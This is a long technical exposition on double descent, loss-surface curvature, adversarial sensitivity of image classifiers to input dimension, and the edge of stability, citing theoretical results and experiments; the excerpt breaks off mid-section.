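Suppose an input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and its target is β·x plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². A linear model predicts w·x, so it has p = d weights, and β is the best possible choice of w. Since the inputs vary equally in every direction, the population loss at w is ‖w − β‖² + σ². No model can avoid the σ² term, so the excess error is the squared distance from w to β.

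Training minimises the squared error on n examples. When n is at least d, a single weight vector achieves the minimum. When n is less than d, infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples exactly, and gradient descent from zero ends at the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution. This is because every step adds a combination of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the expected error of this solution exactly for any n and d.

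When n < d, the fitted weights miss the part of β that lies outside the span of the inputs. That span is a random n-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a fraction n/d of β's squared length, so the missing part contributes ‖β‖²(1 − n/d).

The weights also fit the noise in the labels. If the rows of X are the training inputs, noise η moves the weights by Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹η, and the expected squared length of this move is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each of the n diagonal entries of this inverse equals 1 divided by the squared distance between one input and the span of all the others. That squared distance is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians, and its reciprocal has expected value 1/(d − n − 1). The missing part of β and the response to noise are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add:

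excess error = ‖β‖²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1), for n below d − 1

When n exceeds d, the inputs span the whole space and no part of β is missing. The same calculation, with the rows and columns of X exchanged, gives

excess error = σ²d/(n − d − 1), for n above d + 1

If n is within 1 of d, the expected error is infinite. Any particular dataset still gives a finite error, but datasets with enormous errors are common enough to make the average diverge.

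With d = 100, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formulas give these values:

| Examples, n | Missing part of β | Response to noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A model that always outputs zero has an excess error of 1. With 75 to 125 examples, the trained model does worse than that on average, and it needs 135 examples to do better than it did with 50.

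Near the peak, a single example can change the expected error a lot. The 51st example changes it by only 0.0005, but the 98th doubles it, from 12.2 to 24.5. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains why geometrically. The 97 inputs already in the dataset span nearly the whole space, so although a new input has a squared length of about 100, its component outside their span has a squared length of only about 3. This component is the v in the previous section's |e|/‖v‖ formula, and because it is short, the weights have to move far to fit the new label.

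### The peak as a nearly flat direction

The Hessian of the training loss is 2XᵀX/n, so the curvatures, leaving out the factor of 2, are the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, the smallest eigenvalue is about (1 − √(d/n))². With d = 100, this is 0.086 at n = 200 and 0.002 at n = 110. On the same scale, the population loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction.

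Label noise moves the minimum along each eigenvector by a random distance whose mean square is σ²/(nλ), where λ is now the eigenvalue without the factor of 2. In the flattest direction, this mean square is about 0.015 at n = 200 and about 1 at n = 110, where it makes up more than a third of the total excess error. Moving in this direction hardly affects the training loss but adds the full squared distance to the population loss. The law holds for large d, so its estimates are rough at d = 100 and poor within a few examples of n = d.

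When n < d, the loss is perfectly flat along at least d − n directions, as in the overparameterised networks of the previous section. These directions are safer than nearly flat ones because the training data produces no gradient along them, so gradient descent from zero doesn't move the weights in those directions. When a new example adds curvature along one of them, that curvature is large enough to limit the effect of label noise on the weights if n is far below d. Close to n = d, the curvature is tiny, and label noise determines the final weights along that direction.

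### Changing the number of inputs

The peak also appears when n is fixed at 100 and d varies. With ‖β‖ and σ² unchanged, the excess error is 0.26 at d = 50 and 24.5 at d = 98. Beyond the peak, it falls to 0.75 at d = 200, then rises to 0.93 at d = 1,000 and approaches 1, the error of always predicting zero, as d grows further. In this set-up, the best models have far fewer inputs than examples.

Belkin and colleagues also studied a case that favours large models. The target depends on 100 inputs, but the model uses only a random d of them, and the unused inputs act as additional noise. With 40 examples, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the excess error is 1 for a model with no inputs, about 26 for one with 38 and 0.63 for one with all 100. The second descent ends below the error with no inputs because each added input also removes some of the noise. If the inputs enter in order of importance instead,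 the best model has no more inputs than examples.

### Deep networks that got worse with more data

Deep networks have no comparable formula, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known ones, on networks that are small by current standards. It locates the interpolation threshold by what training achieves rather than by the number of weights. It defines a training procedure's "effective model complexity" as the largest number of examples the procedure can fit with almost no training error. Longer training raises this number, while random labels and data augmentation (altering images at random during training) lower it by making the examples harder to fit. The paper hypothesises that unusual behaviour occurs when effective model complexity is close to n.

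"Deep Double Descent" trained transformers of many sizes to translate German into English, on either 4,000 or 18,000 samples, for 80,000 steps. The larger dataset gave a lower test loss for most sizes. It also moved the peak in test loss towards larger models, since fitting 18,000 samples takes a larger network. For some intermediate sizes, training on 4.5 times as much data therefore gave a higher test loss.

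The effect was milder for images. Five-layer convolutional networks were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 in which 10% or 20% of the labels were random. Four times as many images brought no improvement for networks in a certain range of widths, although narrower and wider networks did improve. When ResNet18, a standard image classifier, was trained at different widths for 4,000 passes through the data, its test error on CIFAR-100 peaked at an intermediate width even with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the test error had only a plateau, which grew into a peak as random labels were added.

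Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that, at the threshold, there is effectively only one way for a network to fit its training data, and that forcing it to fit slightly wrong labels ruins its predictions on other inputs. In support, they found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped considerably near the threshold, as one would expect if each network responded differently to noise. They still describe the mechanism in deep networks as an open question, and a nearly flat direction is only one candidate.

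*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) provides some evidence from curvature. It uses effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the Hessian eigenvalues that are well above zero. Among models with almost no training loss, effective dimensionality closely tracked test performance, even though it was calculated from only the training data. This correlation is across models of different sizes, so it doesn't establish that small eigenvalues cause the peak.

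### What a penalty does to the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty μ‖w‖² to the summed squared error. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that for independent Gaussian inputs, the best penalty is μ = dσ²/‖β‖² for every n. With that penalty, the expected error never rises as n grows.

In the example with d = 100, the best μ is 25. A standard approximation for large random matrices then gives an excess error of about 0.64 at n = 50, 0.40 at n = 98, 0.35 at n = 110 and 0.18 at n = 200. The peak of 24.5 disappears, and the error is lower than before at every n.

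The penalty adds μ/n to every curvature. At n = 110, this raises the smallest curvature from 0.002 to about 0.23, which reduces the contribution of label noise along that direction from about 1 to about 0.0001. The penalty also shrinks the weights towards zero, which removes most of β's component in that direction, but this adds only about 0.01 to the error because β's squared length is spread over 100 directions.

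The proof uses the singular values of X, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Adding an example never reduces any of them. With the best penalty, a direction with singular value s contributes σ²/(s² + μ) to the expected error, which falls as s grows. Without a penalty, the error peaks because a direction's noise contribution jumps from zero when s = 0 to σ²/s² when s is tiny but positive.

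Calculating the best penalty μ requires knowing σ² and ‖β‖, which people rarely do. They can instead choose the μ that works best on held-out examples. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for large n and d, choosing μ by holding out one example at a time works as well as using the best μ.

The guarantee can fail for other kinds of data. In a two-dimensional counterexample from the regularisation paper, 98% of examples have a noiseless label and the other 2% lie in a second direction with a label of +20 or −20 at random. Even with the best penalty for each sample size, the expected error rises from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. This is a small increase in a contrived case, but it shows that the theorem needs its assumptions about noise.

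The same paper tested five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. With too little weight decay (the neural-network version of the ridge penalty), test error peaked at an intermediate width. With the best weight decay for each width, the peak largely disappeared, but no single value was best for all widths. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because training ends before the network fits the noisiest labels. In the *Deep Double Descent* experiments, more data never hurt a network when training was stopped at the best moment, although in one case test error still peaked as model size grew.

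### Tests in larger models

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, possibly because early stopping and stochastic gradient descent already regularise them. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) found only part of the curve in a sweep of small networks on MNIST, with 100 to 60,000 training images and 2 to 10,000 hidden units. Test error fell steadily with width once the networks fitted their data, but the sweep did not reproduce the earlier part of the curve.

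Peaks do appear when a model sees the same data many times. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 34 million to 344 million weights. In every run with repetition, 10% of the training text came from a pool of repeated documents, so documents in a smaller pool were each repeated more often. The loss on unseen text was highest for pools of intermediate size, 1.0 to 4.2% above the loss of a model trained without repetition. For the largest model, the worst pool had about 4.5 million tokens (word fragments), each seen about 155 times. With that pool, the model did no better than one trained without repetition using 67% of the computation.

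A linear regression with duplicated examples has a similar peak, which suggests that the cause is statistical and has little to do with transformers. The experiment with repeated documents tests the ratio of n to p less directly than the translation experiment, because the number of distinct documents and the number of repeats changed together.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, found that test loss peaks at an intermediate network size in image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. They trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million weights on n small photographs of faces (n from 512 to 8,192), each with m fixed noisy copies. The network size at which test loss peaked grew with both n and m. In a solvable model with a random, frozen first layer, test loss peaks when the number of features (the outputs of that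 layer) is about nm, but it starts to rise much earlier, at about n.

Past the peak, the test loss fell only to a plateau above its earlier minimum, because the larger networks were memorising the training images. Networks are commonly trained on each image with about 2,000 different noise patterns, which moves the peak to very large models, so ordinary ones are on the rising part of the curve. Early stopping removed the peak and the plateau, and large networks then gave the best results.

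### When bad minima disappear

In linear regression, the training loss has no bad minima, whatever n and d are. In other models, the ratio of n to d can also determine whether training gets stuck. One example is phase retrieval, where the target is (w*·x)² and the task is to recover w* up to its sign. When n = d, every choice of signs in the d linear equations w·xᵢ = ±w*·xᵢ gives weights with zero training loss. There are 2ᵈ such solutions, or about 10³⁰ for d = 100, and only w* and −w* are correct. Adding one more random example gives every wrong solution a positive loss, with probability 1.

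Some of the wrong solutions may survive as local minima, with a loss slightly above zero, and gradient descent can still end in one. With unlimited Gaussian data they are all gone. The population loss is then

3‖w‖⁴ − 2‖w‖²‖w*‖² − 4(w·w*)² + 3‖w*‖⁴

Its gradient is zero only at ±w*, at the origin, which is a maximum, and at certain weights perpendicular to w*, which are saddles. The bad minima therefore exist because the sample is limited, and for a given d they disappear once n is large enough. The theorem that requires n above roughly p log p proves the same kind of match for losses that meet its conditions.

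Training may succeed while the loss surface still has bad minima, as long as it avoids them. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) cites work on phase retrieval and related problems in which the starting weights and the curvature of the surface determine whether training escapes bad minima. The ratio of examples to dimensions at which gradient descent starts to succeed can therefore differ from the ratio at which the bad minima disappear.

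In the jamming transition, adding examples creates bad minima. The name comes from physics, where loosely packed grains can move until none of them overlap, but above a certain density they jam. Some classifiers use a hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the network gets right by a fixed margin. Each example is then a constraint, like a grain that needs space. With enough weights, training can satisfy all the constraints, but as n grows and p stays the same, training eventually stops at minima that violate some of them. Nakkiran and colleagues describe experiments by Mario Geiger and others on fully connected networks and MNIST, in which the transition came at the smallest number of weights that allowed a training loss near zero. This is the interpolation threshold again, defined by the training loss. Hastie and colleagues call the jamming result closely related to double descent.

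More data cannot remove every bad minimum. Huang and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks, training a "student" to imitate a fixed "teacher" on Gaussian inputs. They used the population loss, which amounts to having unlimited data. With 17 hidden units in each network, only about 13% of 10,000 random starts led to the global minimum. Most of the others ended in families of local minima, each with its own loss. In these minima, one or more of the student's units point away from the teacher's, and the remaining units compensate in a way that keeps the misaligned units from turning back.

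Extra units in the student helped more runs reach the global minimum. With 18 units, between 57% and 64% of runs reached it, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. With 19, the tables differ more, giving 99.63% and 77.5%. The family with a single misdirected unit disappeared once the student had one extra unit, but families with two or more remained. The relevant ratio here is between the widths of the two networks, not n/d.

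The equations behind these results do not contain the input dimension d, but they are easiest to solve when the teacher's weight vectors are exactly perpendicular. Random vectors are only approximately perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.07 at d = 196 and 0.04 at d = 784. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with random weights at d = 196, 392 and 784. The final losses were more spread out at smaller d but still clustered around the predicted levels. These simulations support using the theory at realistic input dimensions, though they still assumed Gaussian inputs and unlimited data.

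### What Gaussian inputs leave out

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the error formula applies only to one linear model with equally varying inputs and one way of fitting it. Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, which can even change the number of peaks in the error. In a simulation from the regularisation paper, d was 30, and half of the inputs had ten times the variance of the rest. Without a penalty, the error peaked near n = 15 and again at n = 30.

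Correlated inputs can remove the rise. Hastie and colleagues analysed a model in which the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables and the target depends on the same variables. Each additional input then gives more information about those variables. For natural settings of the model, the error keeps falling as d grows beyond n, and when d is large enough the best penalty is zero. Pixels in a photograph are arguably closer to this model than to independent Gaussian numbers.

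Uneven variances also make some long moves less harmful. In the Gaussian model, every move away from β adds its full squared length to the population loss. On real data, a move along a direction in which inputs hardly vary harms predictions only on unusual inputs, as in the two-weight model.

The Gaussian results carry over to some other models. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes settings in which, for large n and d, regression on non-linear features has the same test error as regression on Gaussian features with the same means and covariances. But those features stay fixed during training. Most deep networks learn their features from the data, so changing the dataset also changes the features.

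The formulas average over datasets of examples drawn independently from one distribution. An exact copy of a training input raises n by one but adds no new direction, so it does not bring the model closer to the threshold. A single bad label can greatly increase the error even far from the threshold. At n = 50 and d = 100, a typical extra example changes the expected error by 0.0005, but one whose label is wrong by 10 would raise it by about 2, from 0.76 to nearly 3.

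## Theory of input dimension and sensitivity to small input changes

The loss can also jump while the weights stay exactly where they are, because the input has changed. The simplest case is a linear score w·x with d input values. If each value may change by at most ε, the score rises most when ε is added wherever the weight is positive and subtracted wherever it is negative. The score then moves by

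ε (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

Networks usually start training with weights of size about 1/√d, which keeps the spread of the score about the same for any number of inputs d. The absolute values of the weights then sum to about √d, so changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the score moves it by about ε√d. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.28 at d = 784 (a 28-by-28 grey image) and 3.9 at d = 150,528 (a 224-by-224 colour image). If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the score typically has a size of about 1, so the first change is modest and the second is much larger than the score. If each input instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the score moves by only about 0.01 for any d.

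### Input gradients in deep networks

Ian Goodfellow and others used the linear argument to predict that vulnerability grows in proportion to the input dimension d. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected this to √d, because typical weights shrink as d grows, and extended the result to deep networks. To first order, the worst change of at most ε per input value raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. They prove that at initialisation each entry is about 1/√d in size, so the sum grows as √d.

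Each entry of this gradient is a sum over all the paths from one input value to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. The usual initialisation gives the weights entering a neuron a variance of 2 divided by their number. A network with more paths therefore has smaller weights along them, and the two effects cancel, so the size of the entry hardly depends on the architecture. The proof covers fully connected and convolutional layers with rectified linear units, but not residual connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. Average pooling makes the gradients smaller.

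The proof also assumes independent random weights, which trained networks do not have. So Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels wide by copying pixels, and trained separate networks at each size, all with the same number of weights. Because d is 64 times larger for the largest images than for the smallest, the gradient sum should be eight times larger according to the theory. After training, the sum still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks for larger images were easier to attack, although accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. A later section covers a different experiment, in which larger images are given to a frozen network.

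A linear model suggests why training does not remove the effect. Copies of a pixel have equal values in the training data, so their weights receive equal gradients. Gradient descent therefore leaves the differences between those weights at their random initial values. An attacker can exploit these differences by raising some copies of a pixel and lowering others. The training loss is perfectly flat along weight changes that keep the sum of the weights for each pixel's copies fixed, but the loss becomes steep in those directions as soon as the copies differ.

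Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, weakened the dependence on d and removed it when the training attacks were strong enough. At that strength, accuracy on unaltered images had already begun to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness was the same at every image size, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

Adversarial training on about 80,000 real photographs gave a better trade-off at the full 256-pixel resolution than on shrunken copies. The extra pixels in a real photograph carry information that a network can apparently use without becoming more fragile.

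### Errors close to almost every point

Another argument uses only the geometry of the data and applies to every classifier. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the task of telling which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on.

On a unit sphere in d dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with variance 1/d, so most points lie close to any given equator. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the sphere extends down to a height of about 2.33/√d, so a typical point near the equator is about that distance from an error, or 0.23 at d = 100 and 0.10 at d = 500. This tendency of high-dimensional volume to gather near a boundary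 is called concentration of measure.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points at d = 500. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet a gradient-based search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Even if only one point in 10 million were an error, and the errors were arranged to be as far as possible from other points on average, the average distance to the nearest error would be only about 0.23. Below d = 100 the same search found no errors, which does not prove that there were none.

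The number of training examples also mattered. For a simpler network that squares its hidden values, the researchers could calculate exactly whether any errors existed. Training it on 50 million examples produced a perfect classifier. The same training on one million examples produced a network that also made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy. When the researchers started from a perfect solution and kept training, the average loss fell further, but adversarial examples could be found again after 1,000 steps.

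Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which makes each image a point in a d-dimensional cube. Take a class whose label the classifier assigns to no more than half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

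1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. If the class is uniform, U = 1 and the probability for ε = 1 is 99.97%. The formula does not contain d, but a change of the same length becomes less visible as d grows. A change of length 1 spread evenly over all the pixels alters each by 0.036 at d = 784 and by 0.0026 at d = 150,528.

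The guarantee depends on U, however. If a class fills only a smaller cube with half the side length, its density is 2ᵈ, or about 10²³⁶ at d = 784. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 9.3, which is about a third of the full cube's diagonal. The threshold is also about a third of the diagonal for large d, so in this case the growth of U cancels the whole effect of dimension.

The theorem is also weak when the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in the linear argument. For a commonly used limit of 8/255 per pixel, the formula gives a negative probability even at U = 1, so it doesn't guarantee that any adversarial examples exist.

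### Why the number of pixels can mislead

Real images are far from uniformly distributed in the cube. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that image densities become more sharply peaked as resolution rises, because neighbouring pixels are correlated, and that higher resolution should help a classifier. They attribute the sensitivity to the classifiers, not the data. Shafahi and colleagues largely agree that the dimension d is not the cause, but they give the data a larger role.

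They show this with enlarged MNIST digits, where each original pixel becomes a b-by-b block of identical pixels. They prove that if every classifier for the original images is vulnerable at distance ε, then every classifier for the enlarged ones is vulnerable at distance bε, and that the converse also holds. Since the enlarged images, as vectors, are also b times as long, the necessary change stays the same size relative to the image. One direction holds because a good classifier for the original images can handle enlarged ones by first averaging each block, which shrinks the length of any change by at least a factor of b.

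With ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were much easier to fool. With adversarial training, the distance needed to fool a network doubled when the digits were enlarged from 28 to 56 pixels and doubled again at 112, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiment. Enlarging an image by copying its pixels does not make robust classification harder, but ordinary training fails to find the robust solution.

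Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values), which have almost the same d. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of photographs, which lowers U. This is plausible, but photographs are also harder to classify than digits, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty.

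The geometry of real data may allow much more robust networks. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors lay at an average distance of only 1.3. Concentration of measure therefore does not force errors to be as close as they are in practice. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) likewise shows, in a simulation on a 100-dimensional sphere, that a quite robust classifier exists once both classes occupy small enough regions. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that the sphere results alone probably do not explain practical adversarial examples.

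The intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary, may be a better measure than d. Portraits with over three million pixel values might differ mainly in a few dozen respects, such as pose, lighting and face shape. Tiwari and Konidaris (2023), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, studied the regions within which a randomly initialised network of rectified linear units is linear. Their bound on the density of region boundaries along the surface containing the data depends on the shape of that surface and does not grow exponentially with d. On generated portraits, the density differed between paths that stayed among realistic faces and paths that left them. But this density measures how complicated the network's function is, not how easily an attacker can change its output.

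In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) followed closed paths through the input space of trained MNIST networks and found that the predicted probabilities changed much more slowly close to training images than elsewhere. In experiments on thousands of fully connected networks, those with lower sensitivity around test images also tended to generalise better. However, Novak and colleagues measured the average effect of small random changes, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Data with a low intrinsic dimension can make a robust classifier possible, but it also leaves many directions in which the training data never varies, so training does not penalise sensitivity along them.

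### From weight gradients to input gradients

The first layer's link between the weight and input surfaces also gives a bound on the input gradient. Let the layer compute z = W₁x, and let δ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to z. The weight in row i and column j changes zᵢ at the rate xⱼ, so the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is the matrix δxᵀ, whose length is ‖δ‖‖x‖. The input xⱼ changes each zᵢ at a rate equal to the weight between them, so the input gradient is W₁ᵀδ. Its length is at most ‖W₁‖‖δ‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Eliminating ‖δ‖ gives

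‖input gradient‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖weight gradient‖

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) uses this inequality to explain why flat minima might be robust. If a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is proportional to the average squared norm of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. A small sum therefore limits the average size of the output's gradient with respect to the input at the training examples, provided that ‖W₁‖ is not too large and no input has too small a norm.

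The condition on ‖W₁‖ matters because two solutions can be equally flat and still differ in their sensitivity to the input. In the earlier two-weight model, moving from (1, 1) to (−1, 3) left the Hessian exactly the same, but the input gradient more than doubled, only because ‖W₁‖ did.

The inequality is also compatible with vulnerability growing with d. It bounds only the Euclidean length of the input gradient, which does not depend on d at initialisation. But an attacker who may change every pixel slightly benefits from the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and for a vector of length 1 with d entries of equal size, that sum is √d.

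To test the connection, Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST and a convolutional one, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10, with various step sizes and batch sizes. The average weight and input gradients were strongly correlated across the solutions, and large steps with small batches tended to make both gradients small. The VGG-11 result is useful because the derivation does not apply directly to convolutions. A filter acts at many places in an image, so its gradient is a sum over those places, and contributions can cancel in that sum without cancelling in the input gradient.

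The connection weakens further when a network does not fit every example, because the average gradient of the loss can then be zero while the gradients of individual examples are not. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a case with three identical inputs, x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel. Changing the input to 0.99 raises the loss on an example with label 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times the limit from a published robustness guarantee based only on curvature.

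Opazo then perturbed the last internal features, rather than the pixels, of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. In 24% of 10,240 combinations of network and image, changes allowed by the curvature-only guarantee pushed the loss above the guaranteed limit. Adding the missing first-order term gave a bound that held in every case, but it was tight only for tiny changes and dozens of times too large for bigger ones.

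*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) warns that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to correlate with robustness, and instead measures the flatness of the loss after an attack. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023), Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues prove an extreme version of the problem by constructing data distributions for which two networks with the same architecture and arbitrarily close weights both have zero loss on all training and test data. One network is robust, but the other changes its answer on nearly half of the examples under almost any tiny random change, and the share of changes that have this effect approaches 1 as the input dimension d grows.

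The construction places data exactly on the unstable network's decision boundary and uses an output that jumps from 0 to 1, so gradients do not measure the jump. Ordinary data is unlikely to be arranged this way, but the theorem shows that low loss and nearby weights do not guarantee robustness in general.

### Padding images with constant pixels

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, increased the input dimension d without adding information. They spread the pixels of each 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image over a 160-by-160 grid and filled the gaps with zeros, so 24 of every 25 pixels were constant. A ResNet-18 trained on the padded images classified 95.63% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 90.47% for one trained on the original images.

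Bai and colleagues then attacked both networks by changing each pixel, including the inserted ones, by up to 8/255. Average accuracy over five attacks was 0.06% for the original network and 0.00% for the padded one. They call this a loss of robustness, but the original network already had almost no robustness to these attacks. Weaker attacks would have shown whether padding made the network more fragile.

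As the main control, the researchers set the inserted pixels back to zero after the attack. Accuracy recovered to 81.87% on average, ranging from 60% to 88% across the attacks, and they conclude that the vulnerability came almost entirely from the inserted pixels. But the attacks were not designed with the reset in mind, and an attacker who knew of it would optimise the changes to the original pixels alone and might do much better. The recovery also does not show that the loss is steeper along inserted pixels than along original ones, because the attacks are allowed to change every pixel by the same amount and about 96% of the pixels are inserted.

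Other fill values between 0 and 0.5 gave nearly the same accuracy before and after the attacks, but the spacing had a large effect. The first layer moved its filters two pixels at a time. Accuracy after the reset was 0.02% when the padding doubled the width of the image, 27% when it quadrupled the width, and between 69% and 82% for odd factors from 3 to 9. In the doubled images, changes to the original pixels were evidently enough to fool the network.

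The experiment also has no control with images that were only enlarged. The same ResNet-18 computes about 25 times as many internal values for a 160-pixel image as for a 32-pixel one, which could explain some or all of the gain in accuracy.

Still, the first-layer formulas show how a network can stay sensitive to a constant pixel after training. The weight gradient for input j is δxⱼ, which is zero if that pixel is always zero, so in a fully connected layer the data would never change the weights attached to it. The input gradient for that pixel depends on those weights and not on xⱼ, so it can be large. In a convolutional network like this one, the inserted pixels share their filters with the original pixels, and training on the original pixels makes those filters responsive.

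### Sensitivity that more data does not remove

Rajput (2026) argues in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* that a network would keep some unwanted sensitivity even with unlimited, varied data, because inputs that help predict the label in training may be irrelevant or misleading in use. For example, an X-ray classifier may learn to rely on marks left by one hospital's scanner if patients there are more often ill.

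The proof assumes a linear model with Gaussian inputs, in which the target depends on a signal and, with strength ρ, on a nuisance input. Ignoring the nuisance adds at least ρ² to the squared error, so the best predictor must respond to it. If the part of the network after the internal representation can stretch distances by at most a factor L, the representation must move by at least ρ/L per unit change in the nuisance. This result holds for the population loss, so a larger sample from the same distribution does not remove the sensitivity. The theorem does not cover a nuisance that correlates with the target but adds no information about it once the signal is known.

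For deep networks the evidence is experimental. Rajput trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly its internal representation responded to small input changes. Adversarial training reduced this sensitivity from 34.6 to 3.0, but it also made the classes less compact. The typical distance within a class, divided by the distance between class centres, rose from 1.09 to 1.35. Penalising the response to random noise gave a sensitivity of 8.1 and the lowest ratio, 0.90. These results modestly support the idea that adversarial training suppresses some directions but not others, since the ratio does not measure robustness and the ordinarily trained network was only about 70% accurate.

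In the linear case, d should matter even for a perfectly trained model when many independent inputs each help a little to predict the target. Suppose there are k such inputs, each with variance 1 and a coefficient of 1/√k. The best predictor uses all of them, and their combined contribution has variance 1 for any k. Changing each input by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the prediction by 0.01√k, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 1 for 10,000. If the 10,000 inputs are instead copies of 100 independent ones, a predictor that averages the copies moves by only 0.1.

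## Measurements of the loss surface as datasets grow or get harder

The bounds in the earlier sections take curvature as given, but in practice it depends on the data and changes during training. Since 2021, researchers have measured how the largest curvature reached during training depends on the number of training examples, n. They found that it grows with n, in one case almost exactly in proportion. This seems to contradict the theorems showing that the loss surface stabilizes as n increases.

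### Measuring curvature without storing the Hessian

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with 10¹² entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. Researchers avoid storing it by computing only its product with a vector v. This product, Hv, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. Automatic differentiation computes Hv exactly, with a few times the computation needed for one gradient.

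Power iteration uses these products to find the largest eigenvalues. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 50, the first component doubles relative to the second in every round, which amounts to a factor of about 1,000 after ten rounds. The factor by which H stretches the vector in the last round is then the largest eigenvalue. Running the procedure on several vectors while keeping them perpendicular gives the next largest eigenvalues.

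Strictly, this finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which could be negative. In *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, Lowell and Kastner (2024) got a negative eigenvalue in at most 0.009% of training steps. They started each calculation from the previous training step's eigenvectors, so one to three rounds were usually enough.

### The edge of stability

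Gradient descent with learning rate α (the step size) on a quadratic bowl with curvature λ multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − αλ at every step. With α = 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so each step takes the weights to the other side of the minimum but leaves them half as far from it. A curvature of 25 gives −1.5, so each step leaves them 1.5 times as far away. The weights diverge when λ exceeds 2/α, which is 20 here.

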